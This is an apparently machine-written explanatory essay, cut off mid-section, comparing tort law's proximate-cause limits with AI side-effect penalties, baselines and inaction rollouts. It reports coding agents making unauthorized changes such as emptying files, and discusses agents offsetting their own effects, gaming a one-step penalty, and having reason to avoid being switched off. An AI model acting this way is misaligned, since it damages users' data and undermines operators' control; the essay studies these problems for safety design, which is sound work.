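# Proximate cause and scope-of-risk limits as models for how far AI side-effect penalties should reach

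## Why tort law and side-effect penalties both face endless consequences

Tort law is the branch of private law that lets injured people claim compensation from whoever wronged them. Its most common claim is negligence, which covers harm caused by carelessness. The effects of a careless act can continue for years, and courts do not make the careless person pay for all of them. They decide where liability ends using the doctrine of proximate cause, also called legal cause or scope of liability.

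AI researchers face a similar problem when they build agents, programs that choose and carry out actions by themselves. Designers steer an agent with a reward, a number that rises as the agent gets closer to finishing its task. The reward gives the agent no incentive to protect anything it leaves out. One remedy is to subtract a side-effect penalty (also called an impact measure or impact regularizer), which grows with the changes the agent causes outside its task. Designers must then decide how far along the chain of consequences the penalty should count. A causal limit is a rule, applied by a judge or a program, that stops the count at some point.

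Current agents cause side effects while succeeding at their tasks. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave frontier coding agents 150 tasks, each with two hidden tests, one for the task and one for a particular harm. One task was to write a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. An agent prevented the duplicates by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but they completed only 37% without causing the harm. The researchers had picked tasks on which weaker agents had already gone wrong, so the 37% doesn't estimate everyday performance.

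### The parts of a negligence claim

Courts have listed from two to five elements of negligence, according to the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki. The usual list has four: duty, breach, cause and damage. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, counted perhaps two US states that depart from a four-part account. The five-element list splits cause into factual cause and proximate cause, because some scholars think a single term obscures the difference between two questions. The split matters here because only proximate cause concerns where liability should stop.

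The 1998 New Jersey appeals case *Camp v. Jiffy Lube* shows how the parts apply. William Camp left his car at a garage for an oil change. The mechanics needed several attempts to close the hood and did not mention this when Camp came back. About five blocks away, the hood flew up and broke the windshield, and Camp sued for his injuries.

The course outline *Torts notes* defines duty by whether the law holds that type of defendant to any standard of care in that type of situation. A garage owes its customers some care. Breach is conduct below that standard, here the failure to shut the hood properly or to warn the driver. Factual cause means that the injury would not have happened without the breach. Damage means a loss that the law recognizes, usually physical injury or property damage; carelessness that hurts nobody gives no claim, as the legal information site FindLaw explains. The jury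 found against Camp. The appeals court ordered a new trial, partly because the judge had told jurors to look for "the" cause of the accident when there could be several.

Proximate cause is the remaining part, and it can defeat a claim that meets all the others. CALI's open textbook *Negligence*, which reprints the Camp decision, treats factual cause as a descriptive question about what happened and proximate cause as a normative question about whether the defendant should be held responsible for it.

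### Why the "but for" test never stops

Courts mostly decide factual cause with the "but for" test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. This test includes far too many harms. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)* gives the example of a driver, Dante, who carelessly backs into a Porsche in a supermarket parking lot. Dante should clearly pay for the car. But its owner, a leading trauma surgeon, now has to wait for a taxi, so a less experienced intern treats her patient, who dies and leaves a widow. None of this would have happened without the collision, and the widow's loss could have further consequences.

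A court that looks backwards from any single event finds just as many causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists some probable necessary conditions of England's victory over the Spanish Armada, including oxygen in the air, timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity. If omissions count, so does the failure of Martian spaceships to help the Spanish. In a more ordinary case, a railroad carelessly delays a train, and a flood hits the train much later and much further down the line. The train would have missed the flood without the delay, but the delay did not make floods more dangerous.

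In the U.S. Supreme Court's *CSX Transp., Inc. v. McBride* (2011), a case about a locomotive engineer's injured hand, Justice Ginsburg, in a part of the opinion that spoke for four justices, and Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, both quoted with approval a standard treatise's statement that "the consequences of an act go forward to eternity." Roberts gave the example of someone who drops a piano from a window and cracks the sidewalk. Weeks later, a cyclist crashes into a cone set out by the repair crew. Dropping the piano is a but-for cause of the crash, but Roberts took it as obvious that it is not a legal cause.

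The two sides disagreed about what should limit liability. A federal statute of 1908 makes railroads liable for workers' injuries that result "in whole or in part" from the railroad's negligence, and the majority held that the negligence need only have played a part, however small. Roberts objected that this was no limit at all. The majority answered that nobody could point to an absurd award from fifty years of such jury instructions, and that the statute had other limits, since only employees can sue, and only for injuries at work. If the majority was right, restricting which losses count can partly substitute for restricting which causes count, and designers of side-effect penalties could do the same.

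The but-for test is also hard to apply because nobody can observe the world it refers to. Suppose someone carelessly destroys a life preserver and a sailor drowns for want of one. A court has to imagine events without that act and decide what to put in its place. Heavy seas might have carried the life preserver off anyway. The test gives a definite answer only if the people applying it agree on which imagined world to use. It can also exclude too much. When two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither is a but-for cause, yet courts hold liable a person who carelessly set one of them. AI researchers have had to confront both problems, because a side-effect penalty also depends on a comparison with a world that did not happen.

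### How a side-effect penalty works

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, wrote down a form that covers most proposals:

reward = specified reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The specified reward is what the designers wrote for the task. The baseline is the state of the world that the penalty compares with the actual state. The deviation measure, d, turns the difference between the two states into a number. The scale factor, λ, sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task reward. There is no penalty at λ = 0, and if λ is large enough, the agent does best by doing nothing.

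The idea goes back at least to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), in which Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the agent's goal as U = u − μR, where u represents the task and R the penalty. They put an upper bound on u but not on R, so that no gain on the task could outweigh an enormous impact. Their baseline was the world in which the AI was never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagined sending the start signal through an unstable gas that had a tiny chance of blocking it.

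*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) confirms in its literature summary that doing nothing has remained a common baseline, but this baseline can be defined in several ways. A designer can compare the present with the starting state, which is easy to compute but counts every natural change since then against the agent. A designer can also compare the present with a world in which the agent stayed idle from the start. A third option, the stepwise baseline, compares what the agent does now with what would follow if it paused now. Comparing only the next state would miss a harm that arrives a week later, so some researchers add a simulated future, called an inaction rollout. Inaction can also cause harm. If an agent is driving a car on a highway, the stepwise baseline compares its steering with letting go of the wheel.

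An inaction baseline has the same flaw that the two fires reveal in the but-for test. If an agent deletes files in the afternoon that an automatic cleanup would have deleted that night, the deletion causes almost no deviation from the baseline by the next morning. A court can depart from the but-for test when the result looks absurd, but a penalty function applies its comparison regardless of the result.

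Deviation measures vary more than baselines do. Relative reachability, which Lindner and colleagues discuss, is the average reduction, compared with the baseline, in the number of states the agent could still bring about. Breaking a vase scores higher than moving it, because no later action can restore a broken vase. Attainable utility preservation uses a set of goals instead of a count of states. It averages, across those goals, the absolute difference between how well the agent could pursue each goal from the actual state and from the baseline.

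*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a test environment on a grid where patterns of live cells grow and die by fixed rules, some of them with random elements. The agent has to build or remove certain patterns and should leave the rest alone. Because the board changes by itself, no single state can serve as the baseline. The researchers instead sampled 1,000 states from a run without the agent and 1,000 from a run that followed the agent's actions. They compared the two average patterns using earth mover's distance, which measures how much material would have to move, and how far, to turn one pattern into the other. Even two runs without an agent differed by roughly a tenth of the average number of randomly changing cells, so some of the measured impact is noise. Wainwright and Eckersley called their measure a heuristic and conceded that a full account of an agent's effects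 would need theories of causality and moral responsibility.

### Effects without end

Armstrong and Levinstein had already noticed the problem described in *McBride*. They wrote that any action has "repercussions that percolate through the future light-cone", meaning every place and time that a signal from the action could reach. Switching on an AI leaves particles in different positions than they would otherwise have been in, and the differences compound over time. A penalty on all differences would therefore apply whatever the AI did, even if it did nothing.

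Some of those differences would even look important. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins by that one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein did not want to penalize this as a high impact, because many trivial things could decide an election that close. They proposed comparing probabilities in advance instead of outcomes. In one version, designers describe the world with millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any combination of their values.

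Coarse variables help only up to a point. Lindner and colleagues observe that in a chaotic environment, small disturbances can grow until they affect even coarse features such as the weather. Every action then looks like a large intervention, and the agent either stays idle or, if the designers lower the penalty weight λ to get it to act, is barely penalized for real damage. Better prediction makes this worse. A weak agent cannot foresee most of the remote consequences of its actions, which limits how many the penalty counts. That limit weakens as agents improve and can predict further ahead.

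### Where liability and penalties differ

Tort law is thus a natural place to look for limits, but a court's problem differs from an AI designer's in several ways. A court assigns liability after the harm, by looking back at the events that led to it, whereas a penalty has to influence the agent before it acts, when the consequences can only be predicted.

Legal economists think tort liability, like a side-effect penalty, steers choices in advance, because the point of making people pay for past harm is to change what others do next. Corrective justice theorists hold instead that people who culpably cause harm owe repair to those they hurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the dispute open. It hardly arises for AI penalties, because subtracting from an agent's reward compensates nobody. Incentive-based arguments for a legal limit may therefore carry over to AI, but a limit defended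 as fair to the defendant needs a different justification there.

A second difference is fault. In negligence law, proximate cause matters only if the defendant fell short of a standard of care. A side-effect penalty has no such threshold and is calculated for every action, including the one a careful engineer would have chosen.

Recent tests of AI agents look at fault first, which makes them closer to negligence than side-effect penalties are. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers gave 11 language models office tasks with built-in traps, such as two emails with the same subject line, and found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. They recorded the breaches but did not judge how bad the consequences were. The graders in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) first score how far the agent strayed from its mandate, then what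 its unauthorized actions led to. An agent that stayed within its mandate gets the lowest consequence score by convention, much as a negligence court dismisses a claim when there was no breach.

A tort claimant must also show a harm that the law recognizes, to someone the defendant owed a duty, while a side-effect penalty applies to change itself, which Lindner and colleagues stress can be neutral or even welcome. A successful claimant recovers for the loss that happened, however unlikely it was. A penalty on expected effects is small when the risk is small, but it applies every time the agent takes that risk, whether or not anything goes wrong.

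### The server example

A hypothetical case can help compare the limits that lawyers and AI researchers have proposed. An operator tells an agent to free disk space on a server, and the agent deletes log files, which engineers use to trace faults. At least this first step is realistic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Deletions made up 39% of the reports, and 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on.

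The rest of the chain is invented, including every figure in it. On day 6 an engineer cannot diagnose a fault because the logs are missing. On day 7 a clinic's booking system, which runs on the server, fails. On day 8 a clerk at the clinic, working through the backlog, knowingly skips an identity check and releases a patient's record to the wrong person. On day 30 a delay at the clinic makes a voter miss a close election.

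| Day | Event | Probability without the deletion | Probability with it | Loss | Expected added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent deletes the log files | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Engineer cannot diagnose a fault | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 7 | Booking system fails | 0.01 | 0.05 | 200 | 8 |
| 8 | Clerk releases a patient's record | 0.001 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 30 | Voter misses a close election | 0.5 for each candidate | 0.5 for each candidate | any | 0 |

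The baseline is a world in which the agent leaves the logs alone. Each probability is the overall chance of the event, so that 0.05 is the chance of a booking failure given the deletion, by whatever route. Each loss covers only what that event adds, in arbitrary units, and it is a separate question whether anyone could fill in such figures without value judgments. The expected added loss is the rise in probability times the loss. For the booking system it is (0.05 − 0.01) × 200 = 8. With no causal limit the total is

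1 + 1.8 + 8 + 4 + 0 = 14.8

The deletion itself accounts for 1 of the 14.8, and the largest item comes two links later. Probabilities shrink along this chain, but for a while the losses grow faster, so a limit that cuts the chain early discards most of the total. The 14.8 is also incomplete. The leak can keep affecting the patient after day 8, and the table stops at day 30 only to keep the arithmetic short.

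The voter is analogous to Armstrong and Levinstein's breakfast eater. If someone established after the election that the missing vote decided it, the deletion would be a but-for cause of the result. Before the election, the deletion favors neither candidate, so it adds nothing to the expected loss, however much is at stake.

With λ set to 1 and no causal limit, the agent gains by deleting the logs only if the freed space is worth more than 14.8. If the count stops after day 0, the agent gains if the space is worth more than 1. When the space is worth between 1 and 14.8, the causal limit determines whether the agent deletes the logs.

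## Limits set by time and number of causal steps

One way to limit a causal chain is to stop after a set number of steps or a set period. Courts have tried both. AI researchers' side-effect penalties contain similar cutoffs, often as a by-product of how a program simulates the future.

### Fixed cutoffs in the law

In July 1854 a New York Central Railroad engine, carelessly run or in poor condition, set fire to the company's own woodshed in Syracuse. Heat and sparks from the shed burned down a house 130 feet away, and its owner, Ryan, sued. New York's highest court rejected his claim in an 1866 opinion, reprinted in Witt's *Proximate ('Legal') Cause*. Judge Hunt wrote that the immediate result of the carelessness was the loss of the railroad's own shed and wood, and that all further damage was remote. Under what lawyers call the first-house or first-building rule, a railroad pays for the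 building its sparks ignite but not for buildings that catch fire from that one.

Hunt imagined a fire passing from house A to house B and eventually to house Z. He thought nobody would make the railroad pay every owner, so some principle had to separate A from Z. He drew the line after A because a building showered with sparks can be expected to burn, but whether the fire spreads depends on the wind, the weather and the neighboring buildings, which the careless party does not control. He added that people can insure their own houses but not their neighbors', and that unlimited liability would be "the destruction of all civilized society."

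This reasoning shows at most that the line must fall somewhere between A and Z. It gives little reason to put the line directly after A, and Hunt conceded that the spread of fire to other buildings was "not unfrequent." The insurance argument soon weakened too. Witt notes that liability insurance was unavailable in 1866, but that most states began to permit it not long afterwards. *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) reports that every other jurisdiction rejected the New York rule. The rule's result also depends heavily on where the count begins. In this case the first building belonged to the railroad, so the railroad did not have to compensate anyone.

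Criminal law had a time limit called the year-and-a-day rule, under which courts conclusively presumed that an act had not caused a death if the victim survived for more than a year and a day. The UK Parliament's *Law Reform (Year and a Day Rule) Act 1996* (1996) abolished it. HKLRC's *The Year and a Day Rule in Homicide* (1997), a report by Hong Kong's law reform commission, explains that medical advances had created a problem with the rule. Someone who inflicted a fatal injury could escape a murder charge because a life support machine had kept the victim alive for 13 months.

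The English case *Re Polemis* (1921) went to the opposite extreme. Workers handling a ship's cargo let a plank fall into the hold, where it struck a spark. The spark ignited petrol vapor, and the fire destroyed the ship. Although nobody could have expected a falling plank to do that, the Court of Appeal held the workers' employer liable for the whole loss, because the loss followed directly from the careless act and not from independent causes.

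*Polemis* used a directness test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal chain can pass such a test even if it is long and covers considerable time and space, provided that no event of a special, chain-breaking kind comes in between. The difficulty is therefore deciding which events break the chain, rather than counting them. *Polemis* lost its authority in 1961, when another court replaced directness with foreseeability.

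Courts still call some harms too remote, but they don't set a numerical limit on time or causal steps. Abrams recounts a 1995 Texas case, *Union Pump v. Allbritton*, that began when an allegedly defective pump caught fire at a chemical plant. About two hours later, with the fire out, an employee helped with a faulty valve, took a shortcut over a pipe rack still wet from the firefighting, and fell. The Texas Supreme Court held that the pump was "too remotely connected" with her injury. It suggested that the manufacturer's responsibility ended either when the crisis was over or when she left the usual safe path. Neither point is defined by an amount of time or a number of steps. Judge Andrews's dissent in the New York case *Palsgraf* (1928) had likewise treated distance in time and space as one factor among several.

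### Moore's argument that causation fades

A cutoff would be less arbitrary if causes weakened with distance, and the legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that they do. On his view, causation is scalar, meaning that one event can be more or less of a cause of another. Hurd and Moore (2002) wrote in *Negligence in the Air* that causal relations "peter out gradually by transmission through events." At each link, other events also contribute, so the original act's share of the result shrinks. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may be a necessary condition of a business loss today, but so many other events have contributed since then that its share is negligible.

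If Moore is right, a judge who calls a harm remote is reporting a fact about causation, even if only roughly. A penalty that shrinks with distance would have a similar justification, because its size would reflect the degree to which the agent caused each effect.

Critics of remoteness tests point to harms that are distant but plainly attributable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a killer who mailed poisoned candy across the United States and a buried bomb that explodes many years later. A slow poison raises the same difficulty. The delay in these cases does not seem to make the person who set the harm in motion any less a cause of it.

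Moore can reply that time and distance are only stand-ins for the number of events between a cause and its effect. A bomb that lies undisturbed for twenty years may have very few events between its planting and its explosion. This reply answers the bomb example, but it abandons clock time as a measure and requires someone to count events instead.

Beebee (2013) argues in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* that nobody can count the events between a cause and its effect. People can count the weddings in a year, but a wedding contains vows, hymns and an entrance, and the entrance contains individual footsteps. Unless there is a principled place to stop dividing, infinitely many events separate any cause from its effect.

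Beebee accepts that events along a single chain can be put in order, so that lending a gun comes before firing it. But courts need to know how long chains are to treat different cases consistently, and the order of events doesn't tell them that. Moore discusses a streetcar driver who speeds early in a journey and so reaches a spot just as a tree falls there, injuring a passenger. According to Moore, too many events separate the speeding from the injury. Beebee asks how a court could tell whether that chain is longer or shorter than the one from a shipyard worker's exposure to asbestos to a cancer years later.

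She also objects that existing law does not follow any such scale. New Zealand lets Māori claimants seek redress for government acts going back to 1840, about 170 years before she wrote, while the streetcar driver's influence has supposedly faded within an hour or so. A defender of Moore could answer that New Zealand's parliament created those claims by statute for special reasons, but courts also apply ordinary tort law to asbestos harms that take decades to appear. Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, also concluded that scalar causation gives counterintuitive results.

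Abrams defends a version of proximity that requires only knowing the order of causes. We can know that New York is closer to Boston than Philadelphia is without knowing the mileage. Likewise, when one cause works through another, the second is closer to the harm. Abrams argues that a court should trace backwards from the injury and stop when it reaches causes that can bear full responsibility. This avoids Beebee's problem but abandons the idea of fading, because a remote cause is excluded from liability only if a nearer one can bear full responsibility for the harm.

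Even if causation comes in degrees, the common law seldom scales liability to match. *Causation in the Law*, a separate text on the website of the legal philosopher John Gardner, states that a contributor is normally responsible for all of the harm once the contribution is large enough to count as "substantial." The degree of contribution matters for deciding whether someone is above that threshold, so a penalty that fades gradually has no close counterpart in ordinary tort damages.

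### The vase on the conveyor belt

The choice of baseline already serves partly as a causal limit. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared baselines using the example of a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The designers want the agent to take it off and then leave it alone.

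If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has no reason to do anything else, because the vase is still whole, as it was at the start. This baseline causes problems when other people or natural processes change things. In the same researchers' simulated sushi restaurant, for example, an agent gains by keeping a customer from eating their food.

Under the inaction baseline, the agent stays idle from the beginning and the vase breaks. An agent that has rescued the vase is therefore penalized at every later step while the vase stays whole. It does best to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Researchers call it offsetting when an agent undoes consequences of its own earlier actions to lower its penalty.

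The stepwise inaction baseline removes that incentive because it compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, it would stay off if the agent did nothing, so an intact vase no longer counts as a deviation. The agent incurs a penalty for each change once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it.

Used alone, however, this baseline limits the penalty to effects one step ahead. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. The agent is penalized for moving the vase, but the vase is still whole at the next step, so the penalty doesn't include its destruction. By the time the vase falls, it would fall whether or not the agent paused, so the breakage is part of the baseline and is never penalized.

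### Inaction rollouts and the discounted sum

Researchers fill this gap with inaction rollouts. After each action, the program runs two simulations. One starts from the state the agent has just produced, and the other starts from the state that would have followed if the agent had paused. In both, the agent does nothing from then on. If the vase breaks in the first simulation but not in the second, the breakage is a delayed effect of the last action.

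The program still has to know how far ahead to look. Krakovna and colleagues note that an earlier method compared the two simulations at a single future step. This is easy to compute but misses anything that happens later, so it has the same weakness as the year-and-a-day rule. They instead compared all future steps and gave later ones less weight. In simplified form:

penalty = (1 − γ) × (v₀ + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + γ³v₃ + …)

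Here v₀ is the difference between the simulations now, v₁ the difference one step ahead, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a vase breaks after k steps and stays broken, and a broken vase counts as a difference of 1. Then v is 0 before step k and 1 from step k onwards, so the sum is γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a vase that breaks after two steps adds 0.81 to the penalty, and one that breaks after 44 steps adds less than 0.01.

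The formula resembles Moore's theory, with weight decreasing at a constant rate along the chain. It also avoids Beebee's counting problem, but only because the programmer has divided the simulated world into steps in advance, and nothing about the vase determines how long those steps should be.

The differences v still need a definition. For relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues first defined how easily the agent can get from a state x to a state y. They wrote this as R(x; y), the expected value of γᵣ raised to the number of steps the best route takes. If γᵣ = 1, R is simply the chance of ever getting there. The deviation is then

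d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

The "max" penalizes the agent for states that have become harder to reach and gives it no credit for states that have become easier to reach.

A room with two vases shows why the average matters. If we ignore everything else in the room, there are four possible states, depending on which vases are whole. All four are reachable while both vases are whole. With γᵣ = 1, breaking one vase leaves two reachable states, a deviation of 0.5, and breaking both leaves one, a deviation of 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no additional penalty for breaking the other.

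### The open door

Rollouts detect delayed harm when the agent takes the action that starts it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can be too early. In the paper's example, an agent must open the door of a house to leave for a store. If the door stays open, wind will knock over a vase inside, but the agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

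The first case uses the stepwise baseline, again with γ = 0.9 and a broken vase counting as 1. When the agent opens the door, the program compares two futures. In one, the agent opens the door and then does nothing, so the vase breaks a step later. In the other, the agent stays inside with the door shut, and the vase survives. The agent therefore receives a penalty of 0.9 for opening the door.

The agent is now outside and can either close the door or walk away. The vase would break if the agent did nothing at this point, and it also breaks if the agent walks away, so walking away adds nothing to the penalty. Closing the door would save the vase but wouldn't cancel the 0.9 penalty the agent has already received. Since closing the door also takes an extra step, the agent leaves it open. Under a deviation measure that counts changes in both directions, saving the vase would even increase the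 penalty.

A baseline that runs from the start of the task always compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left the house and the vase is intact. The agent is penalized if the vase breaks and can avoid the penalty by closing the door, so it has a reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended this baseline, although it also led the agent to put the vase back on the belt.

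Closing the door is also offsetting, but designers want the agent to do it. Krakovna and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of offsetting by whether the effect being undone is part of the task. Saving the vase from the belt was the purpose of the task, so the agent should not undo it. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, so the agent should close it afterward. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting.

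The open-door case is easier for law because a danger someone has created does not count as a neutral starting point. Anglo-American law usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent a harm, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists an exception for people who caused the danger. A person who opens a door and sees that the wind is about to break something can therefore be at fault a second time for walking away. Under the stepwise baseline, by contrast, what the agent did earlier becomes part of the background as soon as the next step begins.

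Krakovna and colleagues proposed to keep the baseline that runs from the start and to prevent bad offsetting through the task reward. The agent would get a reward in every state where the vase is safe, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. Lindner and colleagues objected that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also make it ignore harms that come with the finished task. They added that many tasks have no definite finished state, and that an agent that keeps getting rewards after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

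Lindner and colleagues suggested using a causal graph, a diagram of which events lead to which. The agent would be allowed to undo any of its effects except those that follow from reaching the goal. This would correctly distinguish the vase case from the door case, but it requires that the task have a clear goal and that someone has drawn the graph accurately. They left the general case open.

Lindner and colleagues also found a fault in the rollouts. Because the simulated agent does nothing after its current action, an action that is safe only as part of a sequence looks dangerous. For example, an agent that jumps cannot prepare its landing in the simulation, and an agent that stops a program to restart it would be penalized as if the program stayed off. They recommended simulating what the agent plans to do next. In the door example, an agent that planned to close the door would then receive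 a smaller penalty for opening it, though the system would have to ensure that the agent kept to its plan.

### What the early experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested these ideas in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Their 2018 experiments combined three baselines with three deviation measures and several variants of each. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 runs, and the researchers averaged the results of 20 repetitions with different random numbers. They rescaled the scores so that the desired behavior scored 1 and the undesired behavior scored 0.

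In the conveyor belt environment, every penalty with the stepwise baseline did well. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability scored 0 because the agents put the vase back on the belt. An undiscounted version that counted only losses of reachability avoided this. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so that version did not penalize the rescue and the agents had nothing to offset.

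In another layout, the agent had to push a box aside to reach its goal, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. Agents that measured only whether they could return to the baseline always took the shortest route, whichever baseline they used. Those using relative reachability took the longer route and left the box movable.

These results show which incentives each penalty creates under favorable conditions. The researchers gave the program a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and for each penalty they picked the best of eight weights using a score the agent could not see. They also wrote that exact relative reachability is impractical beyond gridworlds because it requires comparing every pair of states.

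The 2020 paper replaced the penalty with a bonus for being able to carry out possible future tasks. The bonus counts only tasks that would also have been achievable if the agent had done nothing. In a world without chance events, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The test layouts included a vase on the shortest path, the box, and two puzzles in which agents collected coins from among two or three boxes.

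Agents without a bonus caused one side effect per run with the vase, one with the box, two in the smaller puzzle and three in the larger one. A bonus for being able to return to the start prevented only the broken vase. Calculating the future-task bonus exactly prevented all the side effects in the first three layouts but ran out of memory on the larger puzzle. A small neural network that approximated the bonus could handle that puzzle, but it left an average of 1.04 side effects per run there, compared with 0.12 with the vase.

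None of these layouts contained a delayed harm like the one in the door example, so the recommendation to run the baseline from the start rests on that worked example, not the experiments. A year later, Lindner and colleagues still described offsetting as an unsolved problem and called for a new baseline. By then, other researchers had applied the related attainable utility penalty in more complex simulated environments.

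### How far current tests look

Tests of language-model agents in 2026 have mostly measured side effects after a run, and they tend to count only the immediate effects of the agent's actions. In the file-merging task from *VeriHarm-Bench*, the harm was an emptied source file, which resulted directly from what the agent did. Checking whether the file is empty does not measure the effect on a colleague who needs its contents the next day.

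*Task Success Is Not Enough* scores only the unauthorized change itself. The graders in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* also score consequences, but only those of unauthorized actions. The study of damaged and leaked files measured reach differently, by whether the harm spread outside the agent's project.

Stopping early is practical because a researcher can check a file automatically, whereas checking for a missed appointment three weeks later would need a much larger simulation. But if developers trained agents against scores like the first two, they would in effect be applying a limit close to the one in *Ryan*.

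### The server example under each limit

With no causal limit, the expected losses in the server example add up to 14.8. The table applies four limits to the same chain. The first counts only the deletion, and the second counts everything up to day 7. Of the other two, one reduces each loss by a tenth for every day that has passed, and the other reduces it by a tenth for every link in the chain.

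| Event | No limit | One step | Seven days | 0.9 per day | 0.9 per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the log files (day 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Engineer cannot diagnose a fault (day 6) | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.96 | 1.62 |
| Booking system fails (day 7) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 3.83 | 6.48 |
| Clerk releases a patient's record (day 8) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.72 | 2.92 |
| Voter misses a close election (day 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
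| Total | 14.8 | 1 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 12.0 |

The daily discount gives

1 + 1.8 × 0.9⁶ + 8 × 0.9⁷ + 4 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 7.5

so the agent deletes the logs if the space is worth more than about 7.5.

An agent can easily manipulate the one-step total. If it marks the logs as disposable instead of deleting them, and an automatic cleanup removes them that night, the loss of the logs becomes the second link and the penalty falls from 1 to 0. The railroad in *Ryan* benefited similarly from owning the first building that burned.

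Discounting avoids such a sharp edge, but the total depends heavily on the rate. It is 13.8 at 0.99 per day and 1.1 at 0.5 per day. Applying 0.9 per hour instead of per day removes almost everything after the deletion from the total. Beebee's objection applies to counting by link, which gives 12.0 only because the table has one row for each event. Splitting the booking failure into a software error, a crash and a failed restart would give a lower figure for the same week.

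If the reason for a discount is that distant effects are uncertain, the 7.5 includes that uncertainty twice, because the expected losses already include the probability of each event. A better argument is that an agent's long-range forecasts are unreliable and should not dominate the total, but such forecasts can be too low as easily as too high, and a discount only lowers them.

A time discount works worst for the bomb and the slow poison. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, a one-week delay cuts the penalty by more than half, and a one-year delay makes it too small to affect the agent's choice. An agent choosing between two ways to finish its task would prefer the one whose damage arrives later, even if the damage were equally certain and large.

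The server can also reproduce the open-door problem. Suppose a backup of the logs survives until day 5. With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the expected losses on day 0, and by day 3 the missing logs are part of the baseline, so it gains nothing by restoring them. With an inaction baseline that runs from the start, restoring the logs before day 6 could avoid up to 13.8 of undiscounted expected loss. If the agent restores them to a different machine, the engineer can use them and the disk stays clear. But if the designers reward the agent only once, when the space becomes free, it can also lower its penalty by putting the logs back on the original disk, which leaves the operator with a full disk again.

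## Limits set by foreseeability and probability

Distant consequences are usually harder to predict than near ones, which is part of the appeal of time limits. Courts and AI researchers can also limit a causal chain directly by predictability, counting a consequence if someone could have predicted it, however many days or links away it is. This rule covers the buried bomb and the slow poison, because whoever planted the bomb or gave the poison expected the harm.

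### The Wagon Mound fire

On 30 October 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, an oil-burning ship, carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. About 600 feet away, the Morts Dock company was refitting another vessel at its timber wharf. The company's works manager stopped all welding, asked the manager of the oil wharf whether it was safe to continue, and decided that it was. On 1 November, molten metal fell from the wharf and set fire to cotton waste on a piece of floating debris. The waste ignited the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

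The dock company sued the ship's operators over the fire. The oil had also fouled the company's slipways, but this damage was slight and the company did not claim for it. The Australian courts applied *Polemis* and held the operators liable because the fire followed directly from the careless spill. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the Commonwealth, overturned the Australian decision in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)*. It accepted the trial judge's finding that the operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water.

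The Privy Council thought it unjust that slight carelessness with one trivial foreseeable result should make someone pay for every direct consequence, however grave. It also found *Polemis* inconsistent, because courts would use what a reasonable person would have foreseen to decide whether conduct was careless, but not to decide how much the careless person owed. Suppose B's carelessness causes unforeseeable fire damage to both A and C, and some foreseeable damage to A alone. Under *Polemis*, B would have to pay for A's fire damage but not C's.

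The new foreseeability test can extend liability as well as limit it. The Privy Council added that people should not escape liability for "indirect" damage if they could reasonably have foreseen the events that led to it. A directness test would have excluded some of that damage because another event came between the act and the harm.

### A small risk that was easy to avoid

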